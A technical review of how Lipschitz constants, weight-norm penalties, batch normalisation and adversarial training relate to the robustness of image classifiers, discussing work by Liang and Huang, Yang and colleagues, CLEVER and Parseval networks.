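Avant and Morgansen make the task easier by bounding the anchored constant, which compares the centre of the ball with every other input. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 at the centre and at most 0.5 elsewhere in the ball. Its output then rises by at most 0.5 while its input rises by 1.5, a ratio of 1/3. If neither input is fixed at the centre, the ratio can be 1. The anchored bound therefore depends on how far each unit is from switching at the centre, whereas Fast-Lip treats all undecided units the same.

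### The cost of working image by image

Unlike a global constant, a local one has to be computed again for each image. At 137 seconds per image, computing it for 10,000 images one after another would take about 16 days. Training against a local constant is harder still, because the constant changes as the weights change at every step.

For a single image, one can also check directly whether any input in the ball changes the prediction, without computing the constant. Mixed-integer programs for this check predate LipMIP and need only the forward calculation, while LipMIP must also encode the gradients. Jordan and Dimakis justify the extra work by arguing that a Lipschitz bound can certify large regions of inputs and that exact values provide a standard for judging faster methods. They do not expect LipMIP to scale to state-of-the-art image classifiers.

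### Sampling gradients, and the dispute over CLEVER

Computing the gradient at one input takes a single backward pass, even in a very large network, but the local constant is the maximum gradient norm over the whole ball. Sampling many inputs in the ball and taking the largest norm gives only a lower bound on that maximum, while a certificate needs an upper bound. A constant that is 42% too low, the average error on MNIST in Jordan and Dimakis's table, would make the supposed certified radius about 1.7 times as large as it should be.

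Using gradient ascent to search for inputs with large gradients, as Luo and colleagues do to check the constants of activation functions, usually finds larger values than random sampling. It still gives only a lower bound unless one can prove that the search has found the maximum. A single input with a gradient of norm 10 shows that the constant is at least 10, but showing that it is at most 10 requires ruling out a larger gradient in every other activation pattern in the ball.

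Sampling can fail badly on the networks built from graphs. For a graph with 100 vertices, the unit for a vertex with three neighbours is on only if four inputs all lie within about 0.01 of their required values. Fewer than one in a billion random points of the cube satisfy this, so if every vertex has three neighbours, almost every sampled gradient is zero.

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER in 2018 to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the sampled one. The method draws many batches of points from the ball and records the largest gradient norm in each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how such maxima are distributed when there is an upper limit. CLEVER fits a distribution of this type to the recorded values and uses its upper end point as the estimate of the local constant. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a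 robustness score.

The score is not a certificate, because the fit may be wrong in either direction, as it was in Jordan and Dimakis's experiments. Hashemi and colleagues found that sampling methods did well on a random network with two inputs, but say these methods get worse as networks become more complex.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER fails on networks with gradient masking. Such a network can be nearly flat at almost every input and still change its output over short distances, which makes both CLEVER and gradient-based attacks unreliable. For example, the steep stretch of the clipped line with $k=10^9$ takes up only one part in two billion of the ball of radius 1 around $x=1$, so practically every sample has a gradient of 0 and the score suggests unlimited robustness.

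A follow-up to the CLEVER paper, published the same year in response, extends the method to networks whose gradients are hidden by a non-differentiable step, such as rounding the pixel values. The extension keeps that step in the forward calculation and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This can restore a useful estimate when the evaluator knows which step is responsible and has a good substitute for it. It doesn't help with the clipped line, which has no such step, and the extended score is still an estimate without a guarantee.

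## What weight-norm penalties change and what they leave free

Computing local Lipschitz constants at every training step would take too long, so most attempts to make a network less sensitive penalize the norms of its layers' weights instead. A network can reduce this penalty in several ways that leave its predictions just as easy to change.

### Which norm each penalty reduces

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the training loss. For one matrix this sum is the square of the Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squared singular values:

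$$\|W\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2=\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The spectral norm is the largest singular value $\sigma_k$, so the Frobenius norm bounds it from above, but often loosely. The 100 × 100 identity matrix and a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 10 both have a Frobenius norm of 10. Weight decay penalises them equally, although their spectral norms are 1 and 10 respectively.

A spectral-norm penalty, which Luo and colleagues credit to Yoshida and Miyato, adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\|W_k\|_2^2$ to the loss. The penalty's gradient shrinks each weight matrix only along the direction that the layer stretches most.

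Singular value clipping is a projection that, at intervals during training, lowers every singular value above a limit $c$ to $c$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $c=1$, the singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 1 and 0.5. Spectral normalisation instead divides the matrix by its spectral norm, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.125, so it also weakens directions that were already within the limit.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) point out in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* that clipping a convolution is harder because a convolution cannot have arbitrary singular values. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel with one input and one output channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal. Methods that clip the values first and then look for a matching kernel can therefore miss their target. In a test on four kinds of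 convolution with a target of 1, only Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' method clipped all four correctly. It changes the kernel directly, shrinking the largest singular value and then looking for the next.

### Norm decay and the exact norm of a convolution

Liang and Huang propose a penalty called norm decay, which adds the average layer norm to the training loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W_i\|_p,\qquad p=1\ \text{or}\ \infty.$$

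Here $N$ is the number of fully connected and convolutional layers, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The method is practical because they found exact formulas for these norms. For a convolution with kernel $K$,

$$\|\mathrm{conv}\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j\sum_{k,t}|K_{i,j,k,t}|,$$

where $i$ runs over output channels, $j$ over input channels and $(k,t)$ over positions in the kernel. In words, one adds up the absolute values of all the kernel entries that feed an output channel and takes the largest sum. The formula assumes that any padding around the picture consists of zeros and that the kernel fits entirely inside the picture somewhere. Otherwise no output would use every entry, and the sum could be too large.

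Take one input channel and two output channels, an edge detector and a blur:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&4&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The absolute values of the entries sum to 8 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 8. In the worst case, raising one pixel by 0.01 and lowering its four neighbours by 0.01 each moves an output by 0.08.

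The $\ell_1$ norm instead depends on the largest total effect a single pixel can have on all the outputs. If the kernels move one pixel at a time, an interior pixel is multiplied by every entry of both kernels, and the norm is $8+1=9$. If they move two pixels at a time, the pixel with the largest effect is multiplied only by the two centre entries, and the norm is $4+\tfrac19$, about 4.1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is 8 in both cases.

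These sums are fast to compute. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 256 input and 512 output channels, Liang and Huang computed the $\ell_\infty$ norm 100 times in 0.009 seconds. Two methods for the Euclidean norm took 59 and 490 seconds.

The gradient of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 1 or −1 for the nonzero entries of the channel with the largest sum, and 0 for all others. In the example, norm decay would shrink the edge detector and ignore the blur. After an update a different channel may have the largest sum, and the gradient then jumps to that channel. To smooth these jumps, Liang and Huang keep a running average $h$ of the norm gradients $p$ and add it to the gradient $g$ of the training loss:

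$$h\leftarrow\gamma h+(1-\gamma)p,\qquad g\leftarrow g+\frac{\beta}{N}h.$$

They set the momentum $\gamma$ to 0.5. Their code uses a slightly faster variant that multiplies $h$ by $\gamma$ and then copies in the nonzero entries of the new gradient.

### Whether these norms can replace the spectral norm

Liang and Huang claim that the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms can do the same job as the spectral norm, because each bounds the others. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

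$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\|A\|_\infty\le\|A\|_2\le\sqrt m\,\|A\|_\infty.$$

A layer's $\ell_\infty$ operator norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times its spectral norm, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a layer that takes a whole CIFAR-10 picture, $n=3072$ and this factor is about 55. A row of 3,072 ones has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 3,072 and a spectral norm of about 55, while a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has norm 1 in both. For a convolution, the factor depends on how many kernel entries feed one output. With a 3 × 3 kernel, it is at most $\sqrt{27}\approx5$ on a colour picture but can reach $\sqrt{4608}\approx68$ with 512 input channels.

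Training can therefore lower one norm without lowering the other. A row with 100 entries of 0.1 has an $\ell_\infty$ operator norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. Replacing it with a row whose only nonzero entry is 1 reduces the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm to 1 and leaves the spectral norm unchanged.

Liang and Huang also observed that the $\ell_1$ norms stayed nearly constant while singular value clipping held the Euclidean norms fixed, and they inferred that the two are strongly correlated. But we can infer little from this about what happens when the penalty acts on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm itself. These two norms are easy to compute, and together they give a usable Euclidean bound, since $\|A\|_2^2\le\|A\|_1\|A\|_\infty$. For the edge detector and the blur, each moved one pixel at a time, the bound is $\sqrt{72}\approx8.5$, close to the true value of about 8. For attacks measured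 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which Liang and Huang use, the matrix's $\ell_\infty$ norm is already the right one.

### Smaller weights with the same predictions

Rescaling a network's weights can reduce the penalty without changing the network's function. If a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 1, setting both to 10 lowers the sum of squares from 10,001 to 200.

Shrinking the last layer changes the scores, but it reduces the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so robustness stays the same. It may also raise the training loss only slightly. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss at a correctly classified point with margin $M$ is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$. Halving a margin of 20 raises this loss from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, so even a weak weight penalty can fall by more than the loss rises.

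Penalties may also greatly reduce the product bound and still leave it too large to certify much robustness. If 18 layers each have norm 3, the product is about 387 million. Halving every norm to 1.5 lowers it to about 1,478, a bound that certifies a Euclidean radius of only 0.005 for a margin of 10.

### How batch normalisation undoes a penalty

Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation. For each channel $i$, this operation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation $s_i$, multiplies by a learned gain $a_i$ and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. After training they stay fixed, so the operation is linear apart from a constant shift, and the norm of its linear part is the largest $|a_i|/s_i$.

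Suppose a convolution with one output channel is followed by batch normalisation with a gain of 1. If the convolution has norm 3 and its outputs have a standard deviation of 2, the batch normalisation has norm $1/2$, and the pair stretches changes by a factor of at most 1.5. Dividing the kernel by 10 lowers the convolution's norm to 0.3, but it also lowers the standard deviation to 0.2, so the norm of the batch normalisation rises to 5. With the gain unchanged, the pair still has norm 1.5 and computes the same function, apart from the effect of a small constant that practical versions add to avoid dividing by zero. If a penalty reduced the pair's norm, training could restore it by raising the gain.

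Liang and Huang saw the norms of batch normalisation layers explode in some runs and suspected that this compensated for the smaller convolution norms. They measured the gain divided by the standard deviation, so a falling standard deviation could also explain the increase. When they held these norms at 5 during training, robust accuracy stayed about as low as without any penalty. But 5 is a loose limit, since 17 such layers in a row could still contribute a factor of about 760 billion to the product bound.

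Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same compensation. In a small MNIST network, the lower they clipped the convolution's norm, the larger the norm of the batch normalisation became, and the norm of the pair fell only slightly. They also trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 22.2% without clipping and 24.5% with the convolution norms clipped to 1. Removing batch normalisation from the clipped network raised this to 41.4%. The comparison lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation may have helped for some other reason. Clipping the norm of each convolution together with its batch normalisation gave only 25.0%, although the norms of these pairs were still falling toward the target of 1.

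Because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, weight decay affects those layers mainly through the speed of learning. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, and a shorter weight vector turns further for a given step, so at the same learning rate each step turns the vector about four times as far. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that weight decay has no regularising effect of its own in such networks and only changes how far each step turns the weights, known as the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) supports this with measurements on a 32-layer network. Without weight decay, growing weights cut the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs, and nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new data came from its effect on that rate. If robustness changes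 after someone adds weight decay, smaller layer norms are not necessarily the cause.

### Fitting the data with small weights

The usual loss depends only on the scores at the training points, so it doesn't directly reward a network for being flat around them. Small weights do not guarantee flatness there either. Consider 625 points $x_i$ in 2,500 dimensions, each of length 50 and all at right angles to one another, with labels $y_i=\pm1$ split about evenly. Two networks give exactly the score $y_i$ at every $x_i$:

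$$f(x)=w\cdot x\ \ \text{with}\ \ w=\frac{1}{2500}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad g(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{2500}-1\Big).$$

The first needs only two ReLU units, because $w\cdot x=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot x)$. The second has one unit for each data point, and each unit is off at all the other data points.

| Quantity | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases, after the best rescaling | 2 | 1,251 |
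| Product bound | 1 | 1 |
| Global constant | 0.5 | 1 |
| Local constant around a data point | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Distance within which the prediction cannot change | 2 | 25 |

Weight decay strongly favours $f$, even though $f$ is far less robust than $g$. The product bound does not distinguish the two, and the global Lipschitz constant wrongly ranks $f$ as more robust. The local constant of $g$ reaches 1 only where all its units are active at once, which is far from the data.

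The network $g$ follows a construction in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). The paper studies the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer while giving every training point a margin of at least 1. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution is fragile if the classes are reasonably balanced and there are few training points relative to the number of dimensions. With $m$ points of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, a change of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the prediction at any training point, although a network like $g$ could withstand changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. In the example, these two quantities are 2 and 50.

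Ordinary training tends toward such solutions even without a penalty. Vardi and colleagues rely on an earlier result that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to them, up to a rescaling of the weights, once it classifies all the training points well enough. Their proof does not cover deep networks or large datasets, but in their experiments the same kind of input change flipped almost all labels even with many more training points than dimensions.

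### Liang and Huang's conjecture

Liang and Huang suggest that a norm penalty restricts the networks that training can reach, and that training then keeps clean accuracy high by making the network less flat around the data. This is a conjecture, since they measured layer norms and robust accuracy but not local Lipschitz constants. The comparison of $f$ and $g$ shows that a limit on squared weights can force such a tradeoff. Batch normalisation makes the explanation less convincing for their networks, because it can restore the scale after any kernel is shrunk to meet a norm limit. Limiting the convolutions alone therefore rules out hardly any functions. A change in the effective learning rate might explain the results just as well.

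*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points to another possibility, that norm penalties may do little for flatness near the data without harming it. A classifier tends to be steepest in the transitions between classes, so a penalty on global norms should act mostly in the empty parts of the input space, while a penalty on the Jacobian at the training points should act mostly around the data.

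To test the conjecture, one could train networks without batch normalisation at several penalty strengths and measure the margin and the local constant at the same test images. If the conjecture is right, the local constant will rise relative to the margin as the layer norms fall. If both shrink in proportion, the penalty has only rescaled the scores. The test would need exact values of the local constant on small networks, or upper bounds together with lower bounds from a search. Upper bounds alone would not be enough, because smaller weights can bring them closer to the true value without making the network flatter. One could then add a Jacobian penalty at the training points while keeping the norm limit. If robustness improved with no loss of clean accuracy, the norm limit had not forced a trade-off between the two.

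### Fixing the constant and training the margin

A hard constraint is a limit set before training and enforced at every step. In a 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant cannot exceed 1, shrinking the scores reduces the certified radius, and increasing the radius requires a larger margin. A training objective can reward a larger margin directly, as Leino and colleagues' objective does.

Even the ordinary loss has a different effect under such a constraint. An unconstrained network can bring its loss close to zero by scaling up its scores. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may only reach a margin of 0.5 on some pictures, where the two-class loss is still 0.47. Raising the margin to 1 would lower the loss to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the decision boundary away from the data.

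The constraint has to cover the whole network, including batch normalisation and the places where layers add their outputs. Adding the outputs of two layers of norm 1 can give a Lipschitz constant of 2. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore halved these sums in their ResNet-18. They left them unchanged in a second architecture, where clipping each layer's norm to 1 did not bound the whole network's constant by 1.

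*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* compares seven ways of controlling weights during training. Spectral normalisation and two methods that cap the singular values kept the norms within preset limits, and their validation accuracy came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay. Spectral weight decay, which shrinks the largest singular value slightly at each step, did not enforce a preset limit.

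## What experiments show about layer norms and robustness

In 2020, Liang and Huang trained image classifiers under four norm penalties and found that strong penalties made the classifiers easier to fool. They also found that networks trained on adversarial examples, which are far more robust, had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Both results are evidence against the idea that small norms make networks robust, though neither isolates the effect of the norms.

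### Four penalties on four networks

Liang and Huang tested four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. They trained each one without a penalty and then with weight decay, singular value clipping, and norm decay on either the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norms, at several strengths. They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, which runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

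The penalised networks had almost zero robust accuracy at the common attack radius of 8/255, and even at 4/255. Liang and Huang therefore reduced the radius to 1/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most one brightness step. The table shows robust accuracy (%) at that radius for the strongest penalties in their main comparison.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay (0.01) | Clipping (at 0.5) | $\ell_1$ norm decay (0.01) | $\ell_\infty$ norm decay (0.01) |
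|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

Robust accuracy fell in all 16 cases, by 7.8 points on average. Weight decay at this strength lowered the robust accuracy of all four networks by 3.9 to 12.2 points but raised their accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.1 to 1.8 points, so the penalties had not simply made the networks worse overall.

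Of the 48 networks with milder penalties, 22 were more robust than the same architecture without a penalty and 26 were less robust, including all 12 RegNetX networks. ResNet-18 did better, but its results varied irregularly with the strength of the penalty. The last column comes from the paper's appendix.

| Penalty on ResNet-18 | 0.00001, or clipping at 2 | 0.0001, or 1.5 | 0.001, or 1 | 0.01, or 0.5 | 0.1, or 0.1 |
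|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 14.5 |
| Clipping | 39.8 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| $\ell_1$ norm decay | 37.5 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 24.5 | 35.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm decay | 37.6 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

The best result for ResNet-18, 44.1%, came from the tightest clipping, which lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.3 points. SENet-18 also became more robust at the highest strength of both kinds of norm decay, reaching 42.3% with the $\ell_1$ version, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 93.1% to 78.0%. The other 13 networks at these extreme settings were less robust than without a penalty. Under the strongest weight decay, training largely failed, and ordinary accuracy dropped to between 10% and 53%.

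Liang and Huang describe a trade-off in which robust accuracy typically falls as ordinary accuracy rises. Weight decay on ResNet-18 followed this pattern, but clipping at 1.5 raised both accuracies and $\ell_1$ norm decay at 0.01 lowered both.

Architecture affected robustness more than any penalty did. With no penalty, VGG-11 was 23 points more robust than ResNet-18, while the largest gain from a penalty in either table was about 7 points.

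### Could the drop be chance?

Liang and Huang report one network per setting, and two networks trained in the same way can differ in robustness by chance. Their results with the weakest weight decay give a rough idea of how much. With batches of 128 pictures, this decay would by itself shrink the weights by only about 3% over training, yet ResNet-18's robustness rose by 3.9 points and RegNetX's fell by 3.8. A difference of 4 points between two single networks may therefore be due to chance, and many of the milder results are no larger than that.

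The drop at the strong settings is harder to dismiss, because it also appears without the shared baseline. Four penalties are compared with the same unpenalised network, so if that network happened to be unusually robust, all four would look harmful. Comparing the strongest setting in the main comparison with the weakest setting of the same penalty avoids this problem, because the weakest setting is a separately trained network each time. Robust accuracy is again lower at the strongest setting in all 16 cases, by 7.4 points on average. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 65,000 tries.

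### What the small radius and the choice of norm leave open

All these networks are fragile, and at this radius the comparison shows only which of them resist the smallest change that an 8-bit picture can record. It provides little evidence about how a penalty would affect a network that already withstands changes of 8/255. Still, none of the four norm penalties alone protected against ordinary attacks.

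Some of the penalties use a different norm from the attack. Clipping, for example, limits the Euclidean norm, while the attack limits changes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This mismatch doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because the penalty that matches the attack, $\ell_\infty$ norm decay, did worst. At a strength of 0.01, its average drop was almost 10 points, compared with 9 for weight decay and about 6 for each of the other two. Clipping might still have done better against a Euclidean attack.

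Batch normalisation is a more serious problem because it can restore the scale that a penalty removes. Liang and Huang partly addressed this with runs that held the batch normalisation norms at 5. With norm decay at 0.01, all eight networks were less robust than the unpenalised ones, and one ResNet-18 failed to learn. With norm decay at 0.0001, the results were again mixed, and VGG-11 reached 64.9%, its best score in any of the experiments. A growing batch normalisation norm is therefore probably not the only reason for the drop in robustness, although 5 is a loose limit.

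Liang and Huang varied the penalty, which changes more than the norms. Weight decay, for instance, also changes the effective learning rate, and all four penalties can change the margins. The experiment is good evidence that strong penalties of these kinds lowered robust accuracy in these networks, but weaker evidence that the smaller norms were the cause.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

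In their other experiment, Liang and Huang measured the norms of networks that were already robust. They trained the same four architectures in three ways. PGD adversarial training perturbs each training picture by repeated gradient steps and trains on the result. ALP (adversarial logit pairing) also pushes the scores for the original and perturbed pictures closer together. TRADES trains on the original picture but adds a penalty for how much the output can change within the attack radius.

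Liang and Huang found that the layers of robust networks had $\ell_\infty$ norms comparable to or larger than those of ordinary networks, even though the robust networks withstood attacks of size 8/255 much better. This suggests that large layer norms do not make networks fragile. The norms were especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, and a layer-by-layer comparison showed much larger norms in RegNetX too.

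This refutes the rule that a robust network must have smaller layer norms than a fragile one. But it does not show that large norms are harmless, since the same adversarially trained network might have been even more robust with smaller norms. Testing that would require adding a norm penalty to adversarial training.

The larger norms may also have little to do with what the networks compute. When batch normalisation follows a layer, the size of the layer's weights doesn't affect the output, so the gradient has no component along the weight vector. A plain gradient step $\eta g$ is then perpendicular to the weights $w$, and

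$$\|w-\eta g\|_2^2=\|w\|_2^2+\eta^2\|g\|_2^2.$$

Every training step increases the norm of the weights, and larger gradients increase it faster. Adversarial training keeps the loss high for longer, which could produce larger gradients and therefore larger weights. Weight growth also depends on the learning rate. Liang and Huang started adversarial training at a rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in their penalty experiment, and they do not make clear whether the ordinary networks in this comparison used the same rate.

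For such layers, a large norm is weak evidence of fragility, and for the same reason it is weak evidence that a robust network is steep anywhere. A more informative comparison would take the norm of each layer combined with its batch normalisation, multiply these norms, and divide the product by the margins. The paper concludes cautiously that small norms "may be neither necessary nor effective" for robustness. Liang and Huang's poster for the paper goes further, claiming that their theory and experiments refute the argument that large norms are bad. The theory and the adversarially trained networks do refute it as a general rule, but the penalty experiment does not support a claim that strong.

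### Local constants in trained networks

Local constants should matter more than layer norms, but Liang and Huang did not measure them. Yang and colleagues estimated them in the same year for ten networks per dataset, using the averaged gradient-search ratios described earlier.

The experiments used natural training, which means training on unaltered pictures, and five methods designed to improve robustness. Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss at each training picture. Locally linear regularisation also penalises the loss for departing from linearity near the picture. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all use perturbed pictures. TRADES applies a penalty of strength $\beta$, and robust self-training adds the loss on perturbed pictures to the ordinary loss with weight $\lambda$.

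The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ attack radius of 0.031, and a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, with a radius of 0.005. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, estimated constant | Restricted ImageNet, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, estimated constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
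| Natural | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 62.1 | 887 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 | 52.6 | 4,796 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=0.5$ | 85.1 | 39.6 | 20.7 | 79.2 | 452 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=1$ | 84.6 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 79.7 | 355 |
| Robust self-training, $\lambda=2$ | 83.9 | 41.8 | 23.8 | 81.4 | 394 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 82.3 | 288 |
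| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 79.9 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 82.3 | 397 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 82.1 | 201 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. The architectures differ from Liang and Huang's, so the two sets of results cannot be compared network by network. Together, though, they suggest that adversarial training makes networks much flatter around the data without making their layer norms smaller.

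Networks with a lower local estimate tend to be more robust. If we rank the ten CIFAR-10 networks from steepest to flattest and from least to most robust, the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.68, where 1 means they agree exactly and a value around 0 means they are unrelated. On Restricted ImageNet, the correlation is 0.76. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between networks that trained on perturbed pictures and those that did not. Among the seven CIFAR-10 networks that trained on perturbed pictures, it is only 0.11.

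On CIFAR-10, networks trained with gradient regularisation and with TRADES ($\beta=1$) have almost equal estimated Lipschitz constants, 28.5 and 28.0, but under attack the first keeps the correct label on 21% of the pictures and the second on 44%. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network's estimated constant is 2.4 times as large as the other's, yet its accuracy under attack is 18 points higher. The estimate can miss these differences in robustness because it does not account for margins and because an average can hide pictures where the network is much steeper.

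A result on MNIST supports the same conclusion. In the smaller of two networks, TRADES with $\beta=6$ gave an estimated Lipschitz constant of 2.9, compared with 8.8 for adversarial training, but robust accuracy was lower, at 93.7% compared with 97.2%. About half of that gap comes from images that the TRADES network misclassified even without an attack. Smaller margins could account for the rest.

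Among networks trained with the same method, the estimate tracked robustness much better. Yang and colleagues retrained several networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and usually improves accuracy on new images. On SVHN, dropout halved the estimated constant of the TRADES network with $\beta=3$, from 10.2 to 5.0, and raised its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the constant of the adversarially trained network from 26.2 to 31.6, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%. The constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions in nine of the ten pairs across the two datasets. The exception was natural training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was zero with and without dropout.

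These are single runs, and several of the differences are small. The estimate and the attack both follow gradients for ten steps, so a network with masked gradients would look good on both measures. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 typically fell by one to three points, but for locally linear regularisation it fell from 22.1% to 14.6%. That put this network below the one with gradient regularisation, which is consistent with the two networks' estimated constants.

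### Flat around training pictures, steeper around new ones

In the same experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of the training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Much of the robustness it gained on the training pictures did not carry over to new ones. Measuring the local Lipschitz constant only at test pictures would not reveal this gap.

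To check whether the architecture was the limitation, Yang and colleagues trained a network of the same design with access to the test pictures. It classified all the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and kept the right label for 99.99% of them under attack. The network is useless for classifying new pictures, but it shows that the design can represent a function that is both accurate and robust on this test set. The usual methods fail to find such a function from the training pictures alone.

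Combining norm penalties with adversarial training might still work better than using either alone, because adversarial training affects the function only around the training images, while limiting layer norms restricts it everywhere.

### Evidence in favour of small norms

The best-known positive result comes from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. They start from a bound on the loss. If the network has constant $\Lambda$ and the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ times the change in the scores, then an attack of size $\varepsilon$ gives

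$$\text{average loss under attack}\;\le\;\text{average loss}+\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon.$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss and Euclidean changes, $\lambda$ is at most $\sqrt2$. With $\Lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attack can therefore add at most 0.14 to the average loss. With $\Lambda=1000$, the limit is 141, which is too large to be useful. Like any argument that leaves out the margin, the bound also does not rule out a high loss before an attack, even for a network with a small constant.

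Parseval networks keep the rows of each weight matrix close to orthogonal and of length 1. After each ordinary training step, they apply the update

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W,$$

which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma+\beta(\sigma-\sigma^3)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a singular value of 1.5 falls to 1.31, while one of 0.5 rises to 0.54. The method therefore does more than limit norms, since it also strengthens directions that a layer has nearly lost. Where a residual network would add the outputs of several layers, a Parseval network takes a weighted average, so that the sum cannot raise the constant.

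Cisse and colleagues report that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and were more robust than ordinary networks. Liang and Huang point out that, in these same results, the gain in robustness was slight in most cases and some of the networks became less robust. The results also predate AutoAttack by three years, and stronger attacks often lower the robust accuracy measured with earlier ones. *Parseval Networks* is still a standard reference, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats its claim of better robustness.

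Liang and Huang left Parseval networks out of their experiment because the method constrains the reshaped kernel, whose norm differs from that of the convolution. The norms do differ, but Cisse and colleagues compensate by dividing the layer's output by a factor that depends on the kernel's width. If the orthogonality constraint holds exactly, the convolution's norm cannot exceed 1. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, and the limit may be stricter than necessary.

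Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, argue that a network should be insensitive to small changes in new pictures, and that low spectral norms encourage this. They evaluate their spectral-norm penalty mainly by measuring accuracy on unaltered test pictures. With batches of 4,096 pictures, the penalty gave the best accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a DenseNet from 63.9% to 69.7%, while weight decay reached 67.1%. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the spectral-norm penalty in two of the four combinations.

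This is consistent with Liang and Huang, who also found that moderate penalties often improve ordinary accuracy. But the improvement is not evidence of robustness. Weight decay at 0.01 improved ordinary accuracy in all four of their networks and made all of them easier to fool.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a clipped ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. This network is more recent evidence for norm control, but it is weak evidence for clipping itself because there is no unclipped counterpart to compare it with.

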